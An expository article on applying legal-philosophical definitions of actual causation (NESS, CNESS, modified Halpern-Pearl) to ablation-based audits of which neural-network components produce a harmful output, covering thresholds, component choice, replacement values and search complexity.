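The values that come from outside the model, such as how dry the wood is, make up the context, and the equations determine everything else. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations unchanged, which is what ablation does to a component. The definitions below assume that the equations contain no loops, so each context produces exactly one result.

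The case of the man who drinks poison and is then shot dead before it can work needs three equations:

ShotKills = Shot

PoisonKills = Poison and not ShotKills

Death = ShotKills or PoisonKills

Death means he dies that day. In the actual context, Poison and Shot are both 1, so ShotKills is 1, PoisonKills is 0 and Death is 1. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives equations of the same form for Suzy and Billy, with Suzy's rock in place of the shot.

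A forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, is also a system of structural equations. The input is the context, and each activation is a variable whose equation comes from the network's code and weights. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the system has no loops. Geiger and colleagues point out that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, and that we can measure and set its variables with perfect precision. Nobody can do that with the weather, a brain or an economy.

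An auditor of a network's internals knows the causal model's equations, because they are the ones the computer executed. This removes a common source of disagreement. Halpern (2008), *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, notes that disputes about what caused something often turn out to be disputes about which model describes the world correctly. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, which works with causal models learned from data, warns that many different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. The auditor still has to choose which activations to group together as components, because a human reader would learn nothing from equations relating billions of single numbers.

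### Counterfactual dependence and NESS

Under the but-for test, Y = y counterfactually depends on X = x if both actually hold and some other value of X would have made Y different. In the poison case, setting Shot to 0 makes ShotKills 0 and PoisonKills 1, so Death stays at 1. Setting Poison to 0 also leaves Death at 1, because the shot still kills him, so Death depends on neither variable.

Beckers builds the NESS test from a definition of sufficiency. A set of values is sufficient for Y = y if the equation for Y gives y whatever values the other variables take. X = x is then a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there is a set of other values, W, that meets three conditions:

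1. X = x and all the values in W actually hold.
2. Together they are sufficient for Y = y.
3. W without X = x is not sufficient.

X = x is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to Y = y.

ShotKills = 1 is a direct NESS cause of Death = 1 because it is sufficient by itself and the empty set is not. Shot = 1 is a direct NESS cause of ShotKills = 1 for the same reason, which completes the chain from the shot to the death. The poison has no such chain, because Poison appears only in the equation for PoisonKills, and PoisonKills is 0 because of the shot, not the poison.

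The chains matter in a network because an early component may affect the output only through later ones. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a list, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it because their method kept only components that changed the final output. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect sequences of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences.

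### What "sufficient" means

Halpern objected in 2008 that the NESS test lacks a definition of when a set of events is sufficient. He used Wright's version of the poison-and-shot case as an example. If nobody had fired, the poisoning and the drinking would surely count as a sufficient set, and it is hard to see why a shot would change that.

Wright answers that the victim also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the victim dies either way and only the reason differs. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since a set that needs this one may also need to include the conditions that the victim was not immune and that nobody gave an antidote.

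Fumerton and Kress (2001) distinguish five senses of "sufficient" in *Causation and the Law*. Three concern logic, meaning and what we can know without observation. The two that matter here are lawful sufficiency, where a condition and the laws of nature together entail the result, and causal sufficiency, where the condition causes the result.

Fumerton and Kress argue that lawful sufficiency gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption. In one example, a collapsed bridge stops a ship heading upriver to port, and a second bridge further up has also collapsed. Wright says the second collapse caused no delay because the ship never got that far. But if the ship is below the second bridge and the only channel is blocked there, the ship won't reach port, so the second collapse is a necessary part of a lawfully sufficient set. Requiring causal sufficiency instead would exclude the second collapse,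 but Fumerton and Kress say that using causal sufficiency to define causation comes close to "defining causation as causation".

In a 2011 essay that Beckers quotes, Wright replied that he meant causal sufficiency, which he explained through causal laws. Under a causal law, a particular result immediately follows when certain conditions all hold, and the law runs in only one direction. A set is sufficient if it supplies all the conditions of such a law. Beckers notes that Judea Pearl, who developed the structural-equation approach, describes an equation in almost the same way, as a law for the value that nature would assign to a variable given the values of others. The equation for Death contains two such laws, that he dies if the shot kills him and that he dies if the poison kills him. The fact that someone poisoned him does not satisfy the condition of either law.

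This answers Halpern's objection because it limits sufficiency to one equation at a time. The argument that the victim would have died either way is a valid inference, but it is not one of the model's equations. Immunity and antidotes matter only if the model has variables for them. Wright remains skeptical of accounts based on structural equations because he associates them with counterfactual theories of causation. Beckers thinks Wright is rejecting a useful tool along with a theory he dislikes.

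The reply is a weaker answer to Fumerton and Kress. They wanted an account of causation that doesn't assume causation, but structural equations describe mechanisms that are already causal. This circularity does no harm in an audit, because the auditor already has the mechanisms and wants to know which of them produced a particular output. Halpern says that the equations describe the effects of interventions and that identifying the actual causes requires a further definition.

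Fumerton and Kress also object that NESS only works in a deterministic world. If someone plants a bomb that is triggered at random by radioactive decay, no set of conditions guarantees the explosion, yet planting the bomb plainly caused it. The objection doesn't apply to a model's scores, which a forward pass computes deterministically, but it does apply to the random draw that often selects the next word from those scores. An auditor can avoid the objection by taking a score as the outcome or by treating the draw as part of the context.

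Beckers's definition is still hard to apply in practice because it requires the outcome to hold for every possible value of the other variables. Activations can vary enormously, and an extreme value elsewhere could probably change almost any output, so hardly any small set of components would be sufficient. Halpern's definition of sufficiency had a similar problem, because it required the outcome to follow in every context. If bad weather could have canceled an election, then no set of votes guarantees the winner's victory, and the test finds that nothing caused it. Halpern solved this by considering only a chosen set of contexts. An auditor can do the same with activations, for example by allowing each component only its actual value and its replacement value.

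### Freezing variables at their actual values

Halpern and Pearl took a different approach. They kept the but-for question but asked it under altered circumstances. Their definitions of 2001 and 2005 let the investigator suppose things that did not happen, such as Billy's not throwing, and needed extra conditions to keep Billy from counting as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified this by allowing other variables only to be frozen at the values they actually had. Under this modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

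- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is an alternative setting of X, and a set of other variables W, such that the outcome would not have occurred with X at the alternative setting and W frozen at its actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be several variables at once. Halpern calls each variable part of a cause, and says that in everyday speech people often mean these parts when they say "causes". W can be empty, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause.

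In the poison case, we freeze PoisonKills at 0 and set Shot to 0. ShotKills becomes 0 and the man lives, so the shot is a cause. Setting Poison to 0 leaves ShotKills at 1, and freezing other variables at their actual values can't change that, so the poison is not a cause. It isn't part of a larger cause either, because any change that prevents the death must stop the shot from killing him, and with PoisonKills frozen at 0, doing so is enough without changing Poison.

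Freezing requires us to imagine a man who drinks lethal poison, is never shot and survives. This is odd, but Halpern defends it by appealing to how people argue about such cases. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Freezing holds that second fact fixed while we remove Suzy's throw.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives another example. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause of the rejection. Changing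 her credit score makes no difference, whichever of the actual facts we hold fixed, so it was not a cause.

The result depends on having the right variables. If the only equation were Death = Poison or Shot, there would be no useful variable to freeze, and the poisoner and the gunman would both be parts of one joint cause. NESS would also count both. Halpern says the model needs a variable whose value differs according to which candidate actually caused the outcome. A forward pass contains many intermediate activations that could serve as this variable, but an auditor who groups them into large components may lose the one that distinguishes the candidates.

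### The Counterfactual NESS definition

Tracing chains of NESS causes can also count too many events as causes. Mueller borrows an example from Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking was sufficient for him to survive, so a chain of direct NESS causes leads from the boulder to his survival. Yet he would also have survived without the boulder. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition correctly excludes the boulder as a cause, since without it the hiker survives no matter which other variables are frozen at their actual values.

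Mueller expects such broken chains of dependence to be common in neural networks. A neuron usually affects a later one through many routes, and its effect along one route can cancel its effect along another. A component might push the output away from the harmful answer and also activate a second component that pushes it back. Under plain NESS, the first component would count as a cause of the harmful answer, even though overall it did nothing to bring it about.

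Beckers adds a condition that deals with this and calls the result the Counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition. For X = x to count as a cause of Y = y, it must be a NESS cause of Y = y along some path of intermediate variables. There must also be another value of X that would not have been a NESS cause of Y = y along that path or any part of it. A direct connection, with no intermediate variables, counts as part of every path.

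The boulder leads to survival through the hiker's ducking. Its absence would also lead to survival, but directly. That direct connection is part of the original path, so the boulder fails the test.

The shot passes because it leads to the death only through ShotKills, and without it, the man would have died through PoisonKills, which is not on that path. The shot changed how the man died, but not whether he died. The poison fails because it was not a NESS cause.

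CNESS also corrects a mistake that plain NESS makes when nobody fires and the poison kills the man. Plain NESS counts the absence of a shot as a cause of his death, because it allowed the poison to work. CNESS does not, because firing would also have killed him, by a path that is part of the longer one through the poison.

CNESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition give the same results for the poison, the shot and the boulder, but they can give different results in more complicated systems. Beckers constructs equations in which an event is a cause under CNESS even though the outcome doesn't depend on it, whichever other variables are frozen.

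### The four components under each test

In the four-component example, the harm score is 2a + b + c + 0.5d, and the harmful output appears when the score is at least 2. All four components are on and enter this equation directly, so there are no chains to trace.

The contributions are all positive, so the system is monotone, meaning that adding an active component never undoes the output. An auditor can therefore test whether a set is sufficient with one run, switching off everything outside the set. A is sufficient alone, and so are B and C together. Any set that contains neither A nor both B and C scores at most 1.5, which is too low. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}, so A, B and C are all NESS causes.

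D is not a NESS cause, because its 0.5 never carries a set of the others across the threshold.

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, freezing makes no difference here because no component responds to another. The auditor looks for the smallest groups whose removal stops the output. The output stops exactly when A and at least one of B and C are switched off, so the actual causes are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are also the minimal blocking sets. A, B and C are each part of a cause.

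| Component | But-for | Sufficient alone | NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes | part of a cause | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | part of a cause | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | part of a cause | yes |
| D | no | no | no | no | no |

CNESS agrees with NESS because switching off A, B or C never helps produce the harmful output through the same direct connection. The three formal definitions identify every cause that single ablations missed, and they do not count D as a cause.

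The verdict that D is not a cause can be disputed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes a man who receives half a lethal dose of poison from Jane and a full lethal dose from Julie. Under both NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, Jane is not a cause if Julie could have given no poison, but she is a cause if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done instead, and would count anyone who contributed as a cause.

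The same thing can happen to D. Suppose the auditor ablates A by setting it to an average value that still contributes 1.5, instead of switching it off. With B and C off, A's 1.5 is below the threshold, and D's 0.5 brings the score to exactly 2. D is now sufficient whenever A has at least its average value, so D is a cause under NESS. It is also a cause under the modified definition, because stopping the output now requires changing all four components. The original run is the same, and D's status depends here on what the auditor counts as removing A.

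### Adding a standby component

The four components so far are redundant at the same time. To add preemption, suppose the network has a fifth component, E, which contributes 2 when A is off and nothing when A is on:

e = 1 − a

harm score = 2a + b + c + 0.5d + 2e

In the original run, A is on and E is 0, so the score is still 4.5. The next table shows what happens when the auditor removes components, first with E free to respond and then with E frozen at 0.

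| Components removed | E | Harm score | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | silent | 4.5 | yes |
| A | responds | 4.5 | yes |
| A and B | responds | 3.5 | yes |
| A, B, C and D | responds | 2.0 | yes |
| A | frozen at 0 | 2.5 | yes |
| A and B | frozen at 0 | 1.5 | no |
| A and C | frozen at 0 | 1.5 | no |

Removing A doesn't change even the continuous score, because E replaces exactly what A contributed. Removing A and B together stopped the output before, but no longer does. While E is free to respond, no combination of removals from the original four components stops the output, because either A or E always supplies 2.

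With E frozen at 0, removing A and B lowers the score to 1.5 and the harmful output disappears. Removing only one of them does not prevent the output, even with E frozen. The set {A, B} therefore meets all three conditions of the modified definition, and so does {A, C}. A, B and C are each still part of a cause, as they were before the auditor knew about E.

E is not part of any cause. Its actual value was 0, and the only way to change it is to switch it on, which guarantees the harmful output. Setting E to 0 keeps it at its original value and only prevents it from doing something new, so E belongs in the frozen set W. An auditor who considers only removals could easily get this wrong, because ablating A, B and E together stops the output while ablating any two of them does not, which makes E look as necessary as the others.

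NESS gives the same results without freezing anything. A is still sufficient by itself, B and C are sufficient together, and E's inactivity adds nothing to any set. CNESS also gives these results. A is like the trainee assassin in one of Beckers's examples, who shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot kills directly, whereas his failure to shoot would have killed through the supervisor, so the shot passes the test. Likewise, A produces the harmful output directly, and its absence would have produced it through E.

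An auditor can freeze a component in a real network by saving its activation from the normal run and writing it back during the ablated run. The saved value need not be zero. If E had contributed 0.3 in the normal run, the auditor would hold it at 0.3 and would also have to consider that small contribution as a possible cause.

### Computing actual causes of a network's predictions

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents a program that finds every minimal actual cause of a neural network's prediction under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. These causes are features of the input, not components inside the network.

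The running example is a network that scores loan applicants for risk. The inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the applicant has a high income, high expenses or a negative cash flow. The user has to supply a separate causal model of how these facts affect one another. One applicant scores 0.66, above the bank's threshold of 0.5, and the program looks for the features whose values would have to change to bring the score below the threshold.

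For each candidate cause, the program reverses the features in it. Every other feature can either stay frozen at its actual value or change as the causal model specifies, just as E could be frozen or free. The program leaves some of these features undecided and calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output across all the possible combinations, rather than trying them one by one. If the output stays above the threshold throughout, the program discards all those combinations. If it stays below throughout, the program has found a cause. Otherwise it decides whether one more feature is frozen or free and repeats the calculation. It tries small candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which satisfies AC3.

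Strobel and colleagues' program solved problems with up to 28 features within three minutes each. Since each feature can be changed, frozen or left free, 28 features allow 3^28 combinations, or about 23 trillion. At 30 features, the program finished about two-thirds of the problems in time. Of all the cases they tested, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stopped at the first would often have given an incomplete answer. In a case study of the US food-assistance program SNAP, ignoring the connections between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the study's causal model.

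The same search could in principle run on internal components, using the network's own equations instead of the user's causal model, so no one would have to guess how the variables affect one another. But the program requires yes-or-no variables and has handled about 30 of them, while a language model has thousands of attention heads and neurons with continuous activations.

Sampling is one way to reach larger systems. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* scores a candidate cause by averaging over many randomly chosen frozen sets, rather than requiring that some set reveal a dependence. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. With limited samples, however, the method can miss a cause that only a rare combination would reveal. It also needs a causal model that can simulate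 interventions. The paper applies the method to causal models of outside domains, but a network already provides such a model for its own components.

For internal components, Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes testing each prompt separately. It notes that an attention head with an average patching effect of 0.5 might contribute moderately to every prompt, or be decisive for half of them and irrelevant to the rest. It uses the 2005 definition, which lets the investigator set other components to values they never had, and suggests a greedy search that starts with the other components ablated and restores them step by step. The page lists the program for this test as an unimplemented stub.

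## Fixing the harm, the components and the replacement value

Before running any of the formal tests, an auditor has to choose the harm, the components to consider and the value a removed component takes. Each choice can change the result. Lawyers make similar choices when they apply the but-for test, which Robertson breaks into four steps. The court names the injury, names the careless conduct, imagines that conduct corrected just enough to make it careful, and asks whether the plaintiff would then probably have escaped the injury.

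### The harm

An auditor can ask what caused one harmful answer or what causes harmful answers in general. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 test prompts, but to only 30 when the auditor ablates a component. At least 10 of the original harmful answers depended on that component, but the answer the auditor is investigating may be one that stayed harmful. Tests for actual causes apply to one output at a time, so an auditor interested in the rate of harmful answers has to run them on each harmful output and count the results.

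The auditor also has to decide how bad an output must be to count as harmful. In the four-component example, the threshold is a harm score of 2. If the score were a classifier's rating of how dangerous an answer is, someone would have to choose the threshold. Suppose they chose 2.5 instead. A contributes only 2, as do B and C together, so neither is enough. Adding D's 0.5 to either brings the score to 2.5, so D becomes a NESS cause even though the network and the run are the same.

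| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | But-for causes | Is D a NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {A}, {B, C} | none | no |
| 2.5 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C, D} | none | yes |
| 3 | {A, B}, {A, C} | A | no |
| 3.5 | {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} | A | yes |

If the threshold is raised again, to 3, D is no longer a cause and A becomes a but-for cause. The contributions of the other three components always add up to a whole number, so D matters only when the threshold is above a whole number by 0.5 or less. An auditor who chose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore decide whether D counts as a cause. It is safer to fix the threshold first and then report whether the verdicts change at nearby values.

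Describing the harm very precisely is not a reliable way to avoid choosing a threshold. If the harm is a score of exactly 4.5, removing any of the four components prevents it, so all of them, including D, become but-for causes. Some philosophers have tried to rescue the but-for test this way. For example, if the harm is a death at ten o'clock, the gunman becomes a but-for cause of the poisoned man's death. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, replies that a different cause does not always make the effect different. If he presses the button that sets his alarm clock after his wife has already pressed it, the alarm still goes off at 7 a.m., just as it would have if only he had pressed it. Similarly, the standby component E replaces exactly what A contributed, so the score is the same without A.

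The auditor should also say what would have counted as a better outcome. *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010) argues that courts compare the plaintiff's injury with a specific alternative in which the plaintiff fared better. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) use a similar idea in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* to explain why a man's birth is not a cause of his death just before his 80th birthday. An inquest investigates why he died then instead of living longer, and he must have been born in either case.

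Ablating an early layer may stop a harmful answer by turning all of the model's output into nonsense. The layer is then a poor explanation of the answer, just as a man's birth is a poor explanation of his death. It is more useful to compare the harmful answer with a fluent refusal. The auditor can also check whether the ablation damages unrelated abilities. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) identified five heads whose removal hurt performance on a copying task far more than removing comparable heads did. But with arithmetic as the comparison task, it found only weak evidence that the damage was specific to copying, and the evidence was weaker still in a rerun.

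### The components

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that actual causation is relative to a model. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations that connect them, but the choice of variables is partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the design of the road, while a sociologist might blame the pub where the driver got drunk. Both can be right because the two use different variables.

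Simply redrawing the boundaries between a network's components can create redundancy. Suppose a component X contributes 2 to a score, and the harmful output appears when the score reaches 1. Removing X stops the output, so X is a but-for cause. Now suppose the auditor treats X as two equal halves that each contribute 1. Either half is enough to produce the output, so removing one doesn't stop it, and neither is a but-for cause. If the threshold were 2, both halves would be necessary and the split would create no redundancy.

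Merging components can hide redundancy. In the four-component example, with the threshold back at 2, no single removal stops the harmful output. If the auditor treats A and B as one component, removing it lowers the score from 4.5 to 1.5 and stops the output. The merged component is therefore a but-for cause, but the auditor can't tell from that result that A alone, or B together with C, would have been enough. Merging A with D instead would make D part of a NESS cause, although D did nothing to produce the output.

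The choice of components matters in real models too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two ways of dividing up five language models. One used attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), giving 234 to 1,188 units per model. The other used the individual neurons in those blocks, giving at least 229,376. For each example of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance.

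With the larger units, the selections were consistent but not specific to the task. Under one of the two methods for estimating importance, units shared by at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each selection. But ablating a task's own units reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's. With neurons, the shared units made up a median of just 3.9%, but ablating them harmed their own task far more than ablating another task's neurons did. An auditor working with whole blocks might therefore name parts that the model uses for almost everything, while one working with neurons might get a list that mostly doesn't apply to the next harmful answer.

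The connections between components can also be treated as the units. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for a copying task in two ways. One test kept only the connections the search had selected, and the other kept every outgoing connection from any component where a selected connection began. The second test made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate.

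Components must also be separate enough to change independently. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot be two variables in one model, because the second cannot be true while the first is false. For the same reason, an auditor should not list a layer and one of its heads as two candidate causes.

Two auditors who agree on the units may still ablate them differently. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared a naive way of zeroing heads with a corrected version that acts before the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

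Halpern and Hitchcock suggest defending a choice of variables by adding more and checking whether the verdict settles. An auditor who has tested attention heads could repeat the test with the neurons or directions inside them. But Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that the verdict can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" forever as variables are added, even if each new variable preserves all the relations among the old ones. Such switching requires the new variables to take abnormal values. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but further additions cannot turn it back.

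### The replacement value

Each replacement value defines a component's absence differently. With zero ablation, the component contributes nothing. With mean ablation, it contributes its average output over a reference set of prompts, so the test removes only what was particular to this input. With resample ablation, it contributes its output from another prompt, chosen at random from the reference set.

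Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that these replacements mix up two effects. One is deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input. The other is what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later components, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination that the model never met in training. Their alternative, optimal ablation, sets component A to the constant a* that changes the model's output least on average:

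a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with A set to a, normal output)

L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the average is over the reference set. Resampling draws replacement values without regard to the current input, so its average loss is the average of the losses from using each value as a constant. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest loss, so it never shows a larger effect than resampling, or than zero or mean ablation, which each use one particular constant. All four methods remove everything the component conveyed about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing.

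That extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of that of mean ablation and 17.7% of that of resampling.

The replacement value can also change a verdict in the four-component example. Suppose A is on for three-quarters of the reference prompts and off for the rest, so its average contribution is 1.5. The auditor switches B off, leaves C and D on, and replaces A in each of the four ways. For optimal ablation, L is the squared difference in harm score, so the best constant is the mean.

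| Replacement for A | A's contribution | Harm score | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| Mean | 1.5 | 3.0 | yes |
| Resampled | 2 or 0 | 3.5 or 1.5 | in three-quarters of draws |
| Optimal | 1.5 | 3.0 | yes |

Using zero ablation, the auditor would conclude that removing A and B together stops the harmful output, but using mean or optimal ablation, they would conclude that it doesn't.

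The reference set matters as much as the method. If it contains only the harmful prompt, the mean and the resampled value both equal the value A already had. That value is also an optimal constant, since keeping it changes nothing. None of the three methods then removes anything. The same happens with a large set of harmful prompts if A is fully on for all of them, so the set needs to include prompts on which the component behaves differently.

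Optimal ablation has a further drawback for audits, because it chooses the replacement value that best preserves the model's usual behavior. If that behavior is the harm, this value is also the one most likely to preserve the harm. If ablating the component this way still has an effect, that is strong evidence that the component mattered, but finding no effect is weaker evidence than usual that it didn't.

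Researchers also choose zero ablation for practical reasons. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, used it partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads were necessary relative to complete removal.

Sometimes different replacement values give the same result, which makes a finding much more convincing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add two numbers and then add 1 to the sum. Ablating a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement value was zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt.

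### Activations the model never produces

Replacing part of an activation can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose two neurons' values, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

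Replacing a component's activation can put the network in a state that natural inputs do not produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that the model does not use on natural inputs. The intervention may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The replacement value determines how much the intervention changes the network, so one value may trigger a pathway that another does not.

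In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect this. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. The distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural one predicted this reliance poorly, and did worse than chance in every model on a task about "he" and "she". A better test was to limit later neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

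In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one grammar task did, but these came from a search for effective directions after Liu and Chen had excluded the ones most likely to carry the real signal. The results suggest that simple patching is less risky than an optimized search, although the check could have missed hidden pathways that stay within normal ranges.

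### What should have happened instead

Courts replace the defendant's careless conduct with careful conduct rather than with no conduct, as with the railway engine that lacked a spark arrester. *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (Shavell, 2024) gives the example of a speeding driver, who is liable only if the accident would not have happened at a reasonable speed. *The Rise and Fall of Plaintiff-Friendly Causation* (Black) adds that the imagined defendant meets the required standard but does not exceed it.

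The choice of comparison can decide a case. PastPaperHero's *Perkins v. Texas and New Orleans R. Co* summarizes a Louisiana lawsuit over a fatal collision between a car and a train that was exceeding the railroad's own limit of 25 miles per hour. The engineer testified that he could not have avoided the collision even at 25. The train caused the death if the court compares what happened with no train at all, but the speeding made no difference if the court compares it with a train at 25 and believes the engineer.

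Zero ablation is like imagining that there was no train. Patching in an activation from a similar prompt that the model handles safely is closer to imagining the train traveling at 25, because the component still operates, but as it does when the model behaves well. Patching is usually the better main test for an audit of one harmful answer. However, Li and Janson point out that suitable pairs of prompts can be hard or impossible to construct for general behaviors, and that a value taken from a similar prompt may still carry useful information about the original.

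Courts take this standard of comparison from the defendant's duty, but an auditor has to find one elsewhere. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) says that some default values are more natural than others for a particular context or purpose. An auditor therefore has to show that the replacement value suits the question the audit is meant to answer.

### What an audit report must state

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that ablation results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often leave these choices implicit. The range of tested inputs also matters. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two variables that are always equal on the tested inputs, although only one of them affects the output. A simplified causal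 model that uses the wrong variable can still pass the formal tests, and fails only on inputs where the two variables differ.

An audit report should therefore state:

- **Harm:** the exact output, or the set of prompts and the rate, and what would have counted as a better outcome.
- **Metric and threshold:** how the auditor measured the harm, when they chose the threshold, and whether nearby thresholds change the verdict.
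- **Components:** the units tested, the exact point in the computation where the ablation acts, and whether a finer or coarser division changes the verdict.
- **Replacement value:** the method, the reference prompts, the reason for choosing them, and the results with at least one other method.
- **Other components:** which ones the auditor removed, froze or left free to respond, and the values of any they froze.
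- **Range and side effects:** the inputs the finding covers, any damage to unrelated tasks, and any later activations outside their normal ranges.

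## Finding components that are redundant at the same time

Once an auditor has specified the harm, the components and the replacement value, applying the formal tests means finding certain sets of components. NESS causes are the members of minimal sufficient sets, and when no component responds to another, the actual causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition are the minimal blocking sets. With four components, we could find both kinds of set by checking every combination. A language model has far too many components for that, so the auditor needs a faster way to search.

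### The cost of testing every set

The number of sets doubles with every extra component. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 144 attention heads and therefore 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) sets of heads. At a billion runs a second, testing them all would take more than 10^26 years. The heads form only 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so an auditor can test every pair and perhaps every triple, but will miss any redundancy that appears only when four or more heads are off.

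A more efficient method might find the important sets without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether such a method exists for multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of neuron layers that also occur inside transformers. They proved that it is NP-complete to find a small set of components that suffices for a behavior, or a small set whose ablation stops it. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. They also proved that it is hard to find a set that is only roughly the smallest.

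Some more modest questions are easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues showed that an auditor can efficiently find a sufficient set of components that would stop being sufficient if at least one particular component were removed. Checking for overdetermination is also feasible when the list of candidate components is short, so it is worth narrowing the list before looking for redundancy.

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) consider experiments that silence groups of neurons and record whether an animal's behavior survives. They proved that finding a minimal group of neurons that can sustain the behavior is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder still. The difficulty comes from loops in the circuit, which make it hard even to predict whether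 an output neuron will ever fire. A forward pass has no loops, so an auditor can at least find out what any one ablation does by running the model with that ablation.

These proofs concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to search. Researchers have therefore developed methods that need little compute but can miss redundant components, as well as exact methods that work on small networks.

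### Combining noising and denoising

Testing one component at a time in both directions, as Chen and colleagues recommend, takes the least computation. They sort edges, the connections between components, by the kind of gate they belong to. A gate consists of several sending components and the component that receives their signals.

Their toy model shows how a network can build these gates from ReLU, an ordinary activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In a slightly simplified version, two senders each contribute 1 when on, and x is their total. The receiver computes ReLU(x − 1) for an AND gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for an OR gate and ReLU(x) for an ADDER gate.

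| Senders on | x | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OR gate stays at 1 when one sender is noised (first row to second), and the AND gate stays at 0 when one sender is denoised (last row to second).

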